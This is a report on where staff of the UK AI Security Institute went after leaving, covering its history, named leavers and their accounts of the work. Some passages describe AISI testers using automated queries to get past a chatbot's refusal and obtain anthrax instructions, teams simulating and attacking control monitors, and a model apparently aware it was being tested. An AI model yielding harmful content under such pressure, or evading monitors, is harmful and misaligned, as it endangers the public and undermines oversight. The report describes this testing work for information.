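# Where staff of the UK AI Security Institute go when they leave

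## What the institute is and how its leavers can be traced

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the UK government. It tests the most advanced AI systems, often before their developers release them, and advises ministers on the dangers they pose. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now has more than 100 researchers and engineers. Some came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the systems AISI tests, and those companies are obvious next employers for them. Others came from universities, nonprofits and the intelligence agencies.

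Where staff go after leaving AISI matters partly because the institute has little besides its staff to rely on. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, according to press reports the paper cites, the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The paper calls the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset", which seems right, because companies that can refuse AISI's testers have a reason to let them in only while the testers are good.

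### What AISI does

Much of AISI's daily work is trying to make AI systems misbehave. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four AISI experts got a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When they asked for the ingredients, it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. AISI reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them.

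*Our First Year*, a post by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes two other methods. Automated question sets give a quick reading of what a model can do. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI system's help, and researchers measure whether the help improved their results. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department until July 2026, put the running total at more than 30 in its last annual report (DSIT, 2026).

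DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI the tasks of evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and academics. It also said that AISI would not be a regulator and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model, and AISI does not license anything. A year later Ilott and Leung wrote about government plans to put AISI on a statutory footing, but by November 2026 it still had no power to compel access.

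### From taskforce to institute

The government announced AISI's forerunner, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, Computer Weekly reported. A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many purposes. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a progress report that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it existed because somebody neutral had to test AI systems, or the companies that make them would be "marking their own homework".

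The taskforce kept that name for about two months. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the then technology secretary explained that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent body (Donelan, 2023). The Prime Minister had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government published its functions on 2 November. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, who became director later that year, linked the new name to "a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025).

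Anyone tracing careers has to search for all of these names. One person's continuous employment can be listed under the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute, and old names stay in use after they are replaced. The Civil Service Commission's list of senior temporary appointments, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), still used "AI Safety Institute" for entries dated October 2025.

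AISI's place in government has also changed. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that a new unit serving the Prime Minister would be in charge of AISI. On 30 November, a newly posted page on AISI's website still placed it within DSIT. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). This taskforce is unrelated to the 2023 one, which had a similar name.

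The institute's technical staff grew quickly. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The number passed 30 in May 2024 and had passed 100 by the time of DSIT's 2026 annual report. In May 2026, the New York Times put the total number of employees at "roughly 100". That total should be larger than the technical staff, since AISI also has policy, strategy and operations teams, so one of the two counts is probably imprecise. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year.

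### Which posts count as AISI staff

AISI's technical staff are its researchers and engineers. They work under research directors, senior scientists who each set the direction of a body of research. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a research director in February 2024. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became one at the same time, leading work on AI's effects on society. Yarin Gal was also a research director by May. Irving later became chief scientist. AISI staff also include the director, the chief technology officer and the policy and operations teams. An academic may keep a university chair while working for AISI, so leaving AISI can involve no visible change of employer.

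Ministerial advisers work for a minister, so they count as AISI staff only if they also hold a post there. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the lone researcher whom Hogarth found in June 2023, was AI policy adviser to the Secretary of State. Jade Leung counts because from August 2025 she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

Members of the external advisory board do not count as leavers when they change jobs, because they advised the institute while working full-time elsewhere. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK, lists the 2023 members. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Centre. A mention of the board in a short biography can easily be mistaken for employment at AISI.

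In December 2026 the director is Henry de Zoete. As a government adviser he had a large part in setting up AISI, and he came back to run it in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported. Nate Burnikell, who moved from DSIT, joined him as chief strategy officer. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI posted on 30 November, lists both as AISI's "Directors". Hogarth is still the chair, and Leung is now vice-chair. AISI has also created the post of chief research officer, whose holder would be "co-leader of AISI alongside the Director", according to its job advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*.

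### Leaving and moving

A leaver is someone who left a post at AISI or the Frontier AI Taskforce for work outside the UK government. This excludes AISI's first two directors, who have both left the institute, but not for work outside the government.

Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A director general is one of the most senior officials in a department. DSIT later advertised for a director general for AI and emerging technology, whose duties included overseeing AISI (Civil Service World, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*), so Ilott had very likely moved one step up the same chain of command. His successor, Beaumont, came from GCHQ and returned there in August 2026.

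Leung has changed roles at AISI but has not left, because she still holds a senior position there. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both her full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, "due to personal circumstances". She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. She could be miscounted as a leaver either because she is no longer a full-time official or because she has started work at an American university.

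These distinctions can change the total considerably when few cases are known. The stricter definition excludes Ilott, Beaumont and Leung, but someone who counted every change at the top as a departure would include all three and could describe an exodus of leaders.

### What the evidence can show

There appears to be no complete public list of people who have left AISI. The available evidence consists of official documents, career records such as CVs and staff pages, and leavers' own accounts.

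Official documents cover arrivals best. The civil service must normally fill posts by open competition. The Civil Service Commission regulates that process, and its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the commission let AISI appoint some specialists without a competition, for fixed periods, on condition that senior appointments were made public. The commission's list for April to September 2025 names 15 people at AISI, including a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several engineers. Each was approved for 24 months.

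Each entry gives a name, a job title and an approximate starting date, which is more than most other sources offer, but no departure date. A research engineer who resigned after six months would have the same entry as one who stayed for years under a new contract. The list also omits people whose names the government withheld for confidentiality and anyone below a senior grade or its equivalent in pay. The 24-month term makes it harder to infer motives, because when a specialist leaves after two years, the most likely explanation may be that the appointment ran out.

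Published headcounts help even less, because they don't show how many people left. AISI could have grown from 30 technical staff to 100 by hiring 70 people and losing none, or by hiring 110 and losing 40.

Career records fill part of that gap. A LinkedIn profile, a personal website or a company's staff page can show that somebody worked at AISI and now works elsewhere, and the affiliations on research papers can confirm it. Many biographies give no dates and note only that a person "previously" worked at AISI, which leaves the month of departure and any job in between unknown. A paper published after an author has moved may still list the employer they had during the research. These records are also unlikely to explain why someone left.

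They also favour people who were already well known. The trade association techUK noted the departure of the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury in its summary of AISI's progress, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). An engineer in a testing team would be unlikely to get such a mention. Even senior staff can be hard to trace. Beaumont ran AISI for nearly a year, yet Transformer found that he had little online presence beyond a LinkedIn page listing government roles going back to 2007. AISI confirmed his appointment only after Transformer asked about it. People from the intelligence agencies are probably missing from any list that outsiders compile, whether or not they stayed in government.

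Leavers' own accounts are almost the only evidence of why they left. An interview or farewell post can also explain why they joined and what the work was like. But officials owe the government a duty of confidentiality that continues after they leave, and at AISI it covers much of what an outsider would want to know. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI could not publish all its test results because they often contain sensitive material. The New York Times reported that AISI shares a good deal of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A former tester can therefore talk freely about the pace of government or the quality of colleagues, but can say very little about a dangerous result in an unreleased model.

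Such accounts also come from people who chose to speak, usually after they had a new employer. Someone who has joined an AI company has reasons to be polite about both the company and AISI, which will keep testing the company's models. Silence is hard to interpret, because leavers may say nothing if they are content or if they are prevented from speaking.

If an official list dates a person's arrival, a new employer's page shows where they went and an interview gives the reason, the case is about as solid as public sources allow. Few cases will be that complete. Nobody outside government knows how many people have ever worked at AISI, so counting the named leavers cannot give a departure rate. If ten researchers were known to have joined AI companies, they would still be ten out of an unknown total, and researchers who went somewhere less conspicuous are the most likely to be missing from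 the count.

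## Who left, when, and where they went

Ten named people have left a post at AISI or the Frontier AI Taskforce for work outside the UK government, according to their biographies, their new employers' pages and official announcements. Four went to nonprofits, three to AI companies, two to universities and one to a European regulator.

| Person | Role at AISI | Dates there | Next post | Current post (date of latest evidence) | Kind of evidence |
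|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Research director | About August 2023 to February 2024 | University of Cambridge | Assistant professor, University of Montreal and Mila, on leave for 2026 (November 2026) | Official report, employers' pages |
| Herbie Bradley | Policy adviser and researcher | Summer 2023 to October 2024 | Cambridge PhD, policy writing | Same (April 2026) | Own website |
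| Tomek Korbak | Researcher, AI control | Start unclear; left by 17 December 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI (June 2026) | Own biography |
| Ollie Matthews | Researcher, AI control | Start unclear; left by June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI (August 2026) | Biography |
| Saffron Huang | Secondee, societal impacts | From about September 2023; end unclear | Probably her own nonprofit | Anthropic (undated) | Own website, biography |
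| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | April 2024 to mid-2026 | Resolution | Resolution (mid-2026) | Own announcement |
| Jacob Pfau | Alignment team | Start unclear; to mid-2026 | Resolution | Resolution (mid-2026) | Founders' announcement |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Alignment team | Start unclear; to mid-2026 | Resolution | Resolution (mid-2026) | Founders' announcement |
| Oliver Sourbut | Researcher, loss of control | Start unclear; left by March 2026 | Future of Life Foundation | Same (March 2026) | Biography |
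| Friederike Grosse-Holz | AI and the life sciences | Unclear | EU AI Office | Lead of AI safety there (undated) | Biography, press |

Only Krueger's current post has evidence from as late as November 2026. Some of the others may have moved again since.

### Universities

David Krueger was on the founding team. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that he would help it plan its research before that November's AI Safety Summit. It described him as an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he led a group working on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). He stayed about six months. On 5 February 2024 Hogarth thanked him for helping to set up the organisation and wrote that he was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy.

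Krueger's Cambridge post ran from 2021 to 2024, so he held it throughout his time in government. It is less clear whether he took formal leave. When the taskforce hired another academic, Yarin Gal, it stated that Gal would keep his post at Oxford, but it did not say whether Krueger would keep his. Hogarth's word "returning" suggests that Krueger had put aside at least some of his university work. His government title is also slightly uncertain. CIFAR's *David Krueger*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation that awarded him a chair in 2025, lists him as a former research director at AISI, but neither of the government's two announcements used that title for him.

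In 2024 David Krueger moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he had trained. The following year he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* still listed him as an assistant professor in November 2026 but didn't mention that he is on leave for the whole year. Anyone relying on university staff pages would place him in academia, though he probably now works mostly for the nonprofit.

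Herbie Bradley joined in the summer of 2023 and left in October 2024. On his website he lists his duties as building the team, advising on AI policy, helping to organise the summit and researching ways to test advanced models. As of April 2026 he was a final-year doctoral student in engineering at Cambridge, working on training data that language models generate. He does not say when he began the doctorate, which may have been before he joined the government.

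Much of Bradley's other work is on policy. He advises governments, think tanks and start-ups, and has written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He also started a blog in 2025, and in *About AI Pathways* he introduces himself there as "an AI policy researcher" without mentioning the doctorate. He counts here as having moved to a university because it is the only institution he names as a current base, but "independent policy writer" would describe him about as well.

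Nitarshan Rajkumar is harder to classify, but the ten leavers do not include him because he helped to create AISI as a ministerial adviser. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported in August 2024 that he had announced his departure "from the Institute", and described him as one of its founding members. But in the post UKTN quoted, Rajkumar wrote that he had left the civil service, and he listed AISI as one of several things he had created there, alongside the summit and a national computing programme. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, gives his job as senior policy adviser to the technology secretary, "a role in which he co-founded the AI Security Institute".

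The length of his service is also uncertain. Rajkumar wrote that it was two years, and UKTN counted time at the technology department's predecessor. The Frontier AI Taskforce had reported that he paused a PhD to join the department in April 2023, which would make it about 16 months. By November 2025 he was a visiting fellow at Oxford and a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, and was helping to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Counting him would raise the number of moves to universities from two to three.

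### AI companies

Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before AISI and at OpenAI after it, so he has moved from a company whose models are tested to the institute that tests them, and then back to such a company. At AISI he worked on AI control, or limiting the harm that an untrustworthy AI system could do. At OpenAI he monitors AI agents for signs that they are pursuing the wrong goals. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, publishes his biography, *Tomek Korbak*.

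Ollie Matthews made the same move. According to MATS, Matthews was on AISI's control team, now works on OpenAI's alignment team, and is interested in control and in attacking systems to find their weaknesses. In June 2026, MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* listed 18 OpenAI staff as mentors, including these two, who had both worked on control at AISI. Two people are too few to establish a regular route from AISI's control team to OpenAI, and the overlap may only reflect how few people specialise in control.

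Saffron Huang probably did not move straight from government to Anthropic. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September 2023 that she would join on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit she had co-founded, to help develop tests of AI's social effects. Her own biography says she was a member of AISI's founding team and helped start its work on societal impacts. She is now a research scientist on Anthropic's societal impacts team, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang* confirms, and remains an adviser to the nonprofit. Neither biography says when she left AISI, but she probably returned to the nonprofit before joining Anthropic, because secondees remain employed by the organisation that lends them.

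None of the ten went to Google DeepMind. Huang and Irving had both worked there before joining AISI.

### Dating a departure

An unannounced exit such as Korbak's can be dated by finding the last date he was certainly at AISI and the first date he was certainly somewhere else.

He had left AISI by 17 December 2025, when a copy of his MATS biography listed OpenAI as his employer and AISI as a past one. An older copy with the same wording would make the latest possible departure date earlier. The biography does not rule out a gap between his leaving AISI and starting at OpenAI.

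Only a dated document that places him at AISI can set the earlier limit on his departure date. His biography uses the name "AI Security Institute", which dates from 14 February 2025, but this does not show that he was still there after that day, because people update the names of their old employers. Bradley uses the new name although he left four months before the change, and CIFAR uses it for Krueger, who had been gone for a year.

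The affiliations on research papers are more useful. The latest paper that lists Korbak under AISI would give a rough earliest date for his departure, though he could have left shortly before it came out. A footnote such as "work done while at AISI" would show that he had. Someone whose last AISI paper came out in June and whose biography named a new employer in December most likely left between those months.

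The biographies alone show that Korbak left by 17 December 2025, but they don't give an earliest possible date. The same method shows that Matthews left by June 2026 and Oliver Sourbut by March 2026.

Even an announced move can have several dates. Hogarth presented Irving as a new research director in February 2024. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind for the job in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024. Estimates of his time at AISI could therefore differ by up to four months, depending on the start date used.

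### Nonprofits and the founding of Resolution

Irving is the most senior of the ten. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He started a team for that work soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams. By the end, as chief scientist, he spent roughly 80% of his advising time across most of AISI's research teams and the rest on alignment.

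In May 2026 he announced that he would soon leave, for family reasons, and would start a nonprofit near San Francisco. He planned to keep advising AISI. His position looks a little like that of Jade Leung, who became AISI's vice-chair, except that he gave up his post to run another organisation.

The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and was later renamed Resolution. Three of its seven founding team members came from AISI: Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. Pfau and Holness-Tofts came from AISI's alignment team. The other four were Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Irving was still AISI's chief scientist at the launch, so he probably left after it.

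Resolution aims to find principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, for confidence that it would be safe. Its founders think experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide those reasons. They do not expect any single line of research to succeed, so they want to pursue several at once, in both theory and experiment, and to use AI systems to speed up the work. A handful of research directors will report to Irving, choose their own topics and hire their own staff.

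At its launch, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, between one and two times AISI's £66 million annual budget. They were prepared to seek at least ten times as much if the early research went well. Resolution's current funding and staff numbers may differ from these targets.

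More people from AISI's alignment team were due to follow, but the founders did not name them, so the number who moved from AISI to Resolution is probably higher than three. This may have been a heavy loss for the team, which had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme. How much of the team stayed is unclear.

MATS's *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)* describes Sourbut's work at AISI as modelling and testing for "loss of control", meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. By March 2026 he had left for the Future of Life Foundation, a move unconnected with Resolution. He develops ideas for new projects there, including technology to defend against AI risks and ways to improve collective decision-making. He also continued to deal with British officials and members of parliament on AI governance.

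### A European regulator

Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, a speaker biography from a data protection conference, lists Grosse-Holz's current job as lead of AI safety and mentions earlier work at AISI on AI and the life sciences. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* confirms that the office recruited Grosse-Holz from AISI.

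This move was between two public bodies with very different powers. AISI has to ask companies for access to their models, whereas the EU AI Office enforces rules on companies and, as Transformer notes, its responsibilities include fines of up to 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Because someone can leave AISI without leaving government work, the two need separate counts.

### People who do not belong in the count

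Rumman Chowdhury's time at AISI ended early, but where she went next is uncertain. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in October 2023 that it had recruited her from Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Just over three months later, Hogarth wrote that AISI and Chowdhury would "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects, which he did not name. She may have continued her previous work, and it is not clear that she ever worked full-time for AISI. Including her would bring the total to 11, with one destination unknown.

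The count leaves out Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, the two research directors from Oxford, because it is unclear whether either still works for AISI. A current university page doesn't show that they left, since academics can hold university and AISI posts at the same time.

A post at an AI company does not prove a departure either. In *Alex Remedios*, Remedios describes doing research through Anthropic's fellowship programme and spending "the rest of the time" at AISI, testing advanced models. A search for people with both Anthropic and AISI on their CV would find Remedios as well as Huang, who has left AISI.

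Matt Clifford had joined Anthropic by September 2026, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). He sat on AISI's advisory board but was not on its staff.

### The count by destination

| Destination | People | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 4 | Irving, Pfau, Holness-Tofts, Sourbut |
| AI companies | 3 | Korbak, Matthews, Huang |
| Universities | 2 | Krueger, Bradley |
| Public bodies abroad | 1 | Grosse-Holz |

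The ranking of destinations depends on how moves are counted and classified. Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts all left to start Resolution. Counting that as one move gives eight moves in total, with AI companies leading nonprofits by three to two. If each person were counted separately and Krueger were classed under nonprofits because he is on leave from his university, nonprofits would have five cases and Bradley would be the only academic.

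These ten cases show that people have taken each of these routes, but not what share of leavers goes where. Three of the ten went to AI companies and seven went elsewhere. Even if the ten were a random sample of everyone who has left AISI, the 95% confidence interval for the share who went to AI companies would run from about 7% to 65%.

The sample is also far from random. Six of the ten worked on alignment, control or loss of control, where researchers tend to publish and have public profiles. None of their biographies mentions testing AI systems for hacking ability, although Hogarth named that as one of AISI's main areas of work in his February 2024 report. The evidence for Korbak, Matthews and Sourbut comes largely from one mentoring programme, which publishes a biography of each mentor. A colleague who left for the same kind of job but did not mentor there could easily be missing.

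## What leavers say about working in government

Three former AISI staff, Geoffrey Irving, David Krueger and Peter Wallich, have described working there in some detail. Irving, the former chief scientist, wrote in May 2026 that it was his favourite job so far. Krueger, who was on the founding team, said in 2026 that he had quit quickly, partly because he thought the work inadequate. Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, spoke the same year about civil service practices that make it hard to recruit and keep experts.

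Wallich now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, a US nonprofit focused on AI safety, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, went to the policy think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Adding them to the ten leavers already named brings the total to 12, of whom six went to nonprofits.

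All three main witnesses have an interest in how people see AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, his May 2026 essay, Irving invited senior researchers to apply for his job and said he would stay on as an adviser. AISI still quotes his praise on its recruitment page, where it labels him "Former Chief Scientist". Krueger runs Evitable, whose campaign for international limits on AI is easier to justify if safety testing does not work. Wallich is relaunching a fellowship that helps to fill AI safety jobs, and a shortage of talent strengthens the case for it. Their remarks are most convincing when they go against these interests, as when Irving says that AISI finds it hard to hire senior researchers.

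There is no known account of working at AISI from anyone who left for an AI company. Tomek Korbak, Ollie Matthews and Saffron Huang may have discussed it somewhere, but their biographies only list what they did there. Joseph Bloom, a serving team leader who was recruiting at the time, wrote in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that senior staff are more likely to be people who could work at an AI company and have chosen not to, so they have little need to impress one, though some junior staff may hope for such a job. Anyone with that hope has a reason not to criticise the companies, before or after moving.

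### Influence on policy

Irving's most specific example of influence comes from his first few days at AISI, in spring 2024. Colleagues asked him to check the technical accuracy of the wording of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at an international summit that May. He then went to Seoul with the UK delegation. He does not say which words he changed, so it is hard to judge how much difference he made.

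Irving's other public example is AISI's testing of Mythos, an Anthropic model. He wrote in May 2026 that the results had received wide attention in the UK government and in other governments. The New York Times gave this some independent support the same month, reporting that AISI's work was becoming a blueprint for other countries and that the Trump administration was considering rules, similar to AISI's approach, for vetting AI models. Outsiders cannot check Irving's further claim that much of AISI's influence was behind the scenes, "and I assure you it is happening".

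In mid-2026 he told 80,000 Hours how AISI brought research to other governments. It would combine its own findings with those of independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo and present them together. Officials took more notice than they would have if METR and Apollo had approached them directly, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Working in government also brought him closer to national security officials, who know things about the risks that AI researchers do not.

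He concluded from this that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. The companies already employ a lot of them, so one more adds little. If one left, colleagues would take over some of the work. He conceded that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He had left government by then, but he thought the same argument also favoured working at nonprofits.

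Wallich gives a smaller example. He and an AISI colleague developed training on advanced AI that had reached more than 400 civil servants by 2026.

Krueger disagrees with Irving about the value of the work. In interviews with Mattila in April and June 2026 for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger said that AISI had concentrated on technical research and safety testing, which he thinks is an immature field that will predictably fail and in the meantime "provides false assurances". He gave a recent Anthropic release as an example. He said the company could not evaluate the model properly, was fairly sure the model knew it was being tested, and in the end relied on "vibes".

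Irving accepts much of the evidence behind this criticism. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast host's summary of an interview from early 2026, reports his view that current safety techniques are unlikely to be highly reliable and could all fail at once for the same reason. According to the summary, AISI's attackers had always managed to get past a model's safeguards, and models' awareness of being tested was a growing problem. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was now or some time ago.

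Irving and Krueger differ over what governments will do with imperfect tests. Irving argued in *Why I joined AISI* in 2024 that exposing risks and uncertainties helps governments make informed decisions. A test that uncovers a weakness is useful for this even if no test can prove that a model is safe. Krueger's worry applies best when a model passes and officials relax. AISI's success in getting anthrax instructions out of a chatbot is unlikely to have reassured anyone, but a pass by a model that had recognised it was being tested might. Neither man names a minister or official who became more or less cautious because of something AISI found, so their accounts don't show which effect is larger.

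Krueger also judges AISI by a standard that no testing institute could meet. He thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the current course, and he wants governments to get rid of the largest AI data centres and the most advanced chips. He left in early 2024, when AISI had 23 technical researchers, so his comments on later testing are an outsider's opinion, though a well-informed one.

### Research inside government

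When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, which had the best models and the most computing power. But he had concluded that AI companies could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they wanted to. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he said that research was not progressing fast enough, so "I need to work on coordination instead".

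In May 2026 he called this "a bad take". He now thinks that only some safety research is easiest to do in a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) or full access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. He thinks companies pursue a narrow range of approaches because their staff can come to believe that this is the research that matters, and because of company culture and some groupthink. Independent researchers can try other approaches, and he came to value AISI partly as an independent research organisation that happened to be in government.

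He had returned to research well before he wrote this. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others were already testing models. Somebody replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. By the time he wrote his 2024 essay, he was spending most of his time on research into safety cases for loss of control.

His technical advising later shifted from about 80% on safety cases to about 80% across most of AISI's research teams. Even at the start, about 20% of that time went on broader questions, such as the statistics of tests, how to draw out a model's full abilities and how fast AI might advance. He advised on policy throughout and counted that separately, so the shift was not a move from research into policy.

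He links the change to differences between the risks. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have put safeguards in place that AISI can attack. Experts disagree much more about loss of control. When AISI began its research on AI control, no developer was using safeguards against that risk, so one team of AISI researchers had to simulate them while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind. He considers alignment even harder to study. A single safety case team could not cover such different kinds of work, so AISI split it up.

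By his own account, most of his other expectations proved correct. In 2024 he had given two main reasons for joining, which were that safety research was progressing too slowly and that too few people were working on coordination between companies and governments. He repeated both in 2026. He had joined without being sure he would enjoy work close to policy, but he did. Before accepting the job, he consulted many people, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

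Two of his earlier statements had a more mixed record. He had written that risky actions are easier to avoid when there are many safe and useful alternatives, and that AISI could do a great deal to create more of them. By 2026 he thought the range of alternatives had seemed to narrow for some years but had recently expanded enormously, which made him more optimistic about government work. He had also told TIME in 2024 that there "may be future developments on the regulatory side", but AISI still had no power to compel companies when he left. In early 2026 he thought voluntary cooperation was working well, although some developers were not taking part.

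He had left industry partly for a more personal reason. Safety research inside a company also speeds up AI progress, and although he thought the benefits often outweighed that risk, he found the argument "uneasy to live in day to day". He found working at AISI a relief, and when he left in 2026 he did not go back to a company.

### Working conditions

Irving wrote in May 2026 that government friction at AISI had in many ways decreased, and that officials tended to allow staff more unusual freedoms when they used the ones they had to produce results. A little later he told 80,000 Hours that AISI had been less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived, partly because it was small, and had become somewhat more bureaucratic as it grew, though staff kept working to simplify its procedures. Both statements could be true if the rest of government interfered less while AISI's own procedures increased.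 His experience may have been unusual, since a chief scientist has more access to senior decision-makers than a junior engineer.

Wallich was more critical, though of the UK public sector in general rather than AISI alone. He told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff. He also said that security clearance is slow and can keep recent arrivals to the UK from sharing their expertise in classified settings. Practices meant to make hiring fair, such as hiding candidates' names or putting everyone through a standard panel, may lead recruiters to miss somebody with a rare technical skill. Wallich also thinks people overlook the problem of public sector pay.

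AISI has found ways around some of this. Wallich mentioned special approvals that let it hire specialists more quickly, which may be one of the freedoms Irving had in mind. But according to Irving, AISI still attracts talented junior people much more easily than senior researchers, and the junior staff sometimes need more experienced advice. He had a reason to say so, because he wanted senior people to apply, but it was also an unflattering admission about an organisation he was promoting.

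Krueger complained that he could not continue his public outreach at AISI. In 2023 he had initiated a statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He does not say whether a formal rule stopped him from doing more outreach or whether the job left no room for it. AISI staff could speak in public to some extent, since Irving gave a long podcast interview while chief scientist. Krueger probably wanted to do something closer to campaigning, which is difficult for anyone working in government.

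Herbie Bradley has also talked about AISI, in an interview with Bektimirova in *The Codemakers*. They discussed lessons from the institute about state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it sets out to do, and how Britain could build an advantage in AI. The notice for the interview doesn't give his answers, so it is unclear from the notice whether he shares Irving's view that results earned AISI its freedom. Bradley says on his website that he helped build the team, which would make him a useful witness on how a government recruits technical experts from scratch.

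### Reasons for leaving and for the next job

Irving left for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. This explains why he moved, but not why he started a nonprofit rather than returning to an AI company.

The founders of Resolution, his new nonprofit, answered that question when they launched it. They acknowledged that joining a company would have given them access to advanced models, good security and a view of how developers train their systems. They had two main reasons for staying independent. If their research found only obstacles to making superintelligent AI safe, they wanted to say so publicly, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also thought that safety research at AI companies had settled on too few approaches, most of them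 purely experimental, and that new recruits promised freedom to try something else might still be drawn into urgent work on current models. They expected some of the same pressure at Resolution.

Irving later corrected the first of these reasons. The founders had written that they "might need to yell", which sounded like a last resort. He told 80,000 Hours that he would rather publish obstacles and successes all the time and have researchers celebrate both. His example was research on P versus NP, an unsolved problem about the limits of efficient computation, where some of the best-known results show why whole families of proof will not work.

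These reasons explain why Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts did not join an AI company, but not why Pfau and Holness-Tofts left government. The founders compared their plan with working at a company, not with staying at AISI. Irving did say that AISI's alignment team had tried to expand the field by bringing in more researchers, whereas Resolution would spend more heavily on using AI to automate research, but he did not say that this was why anyone had left.

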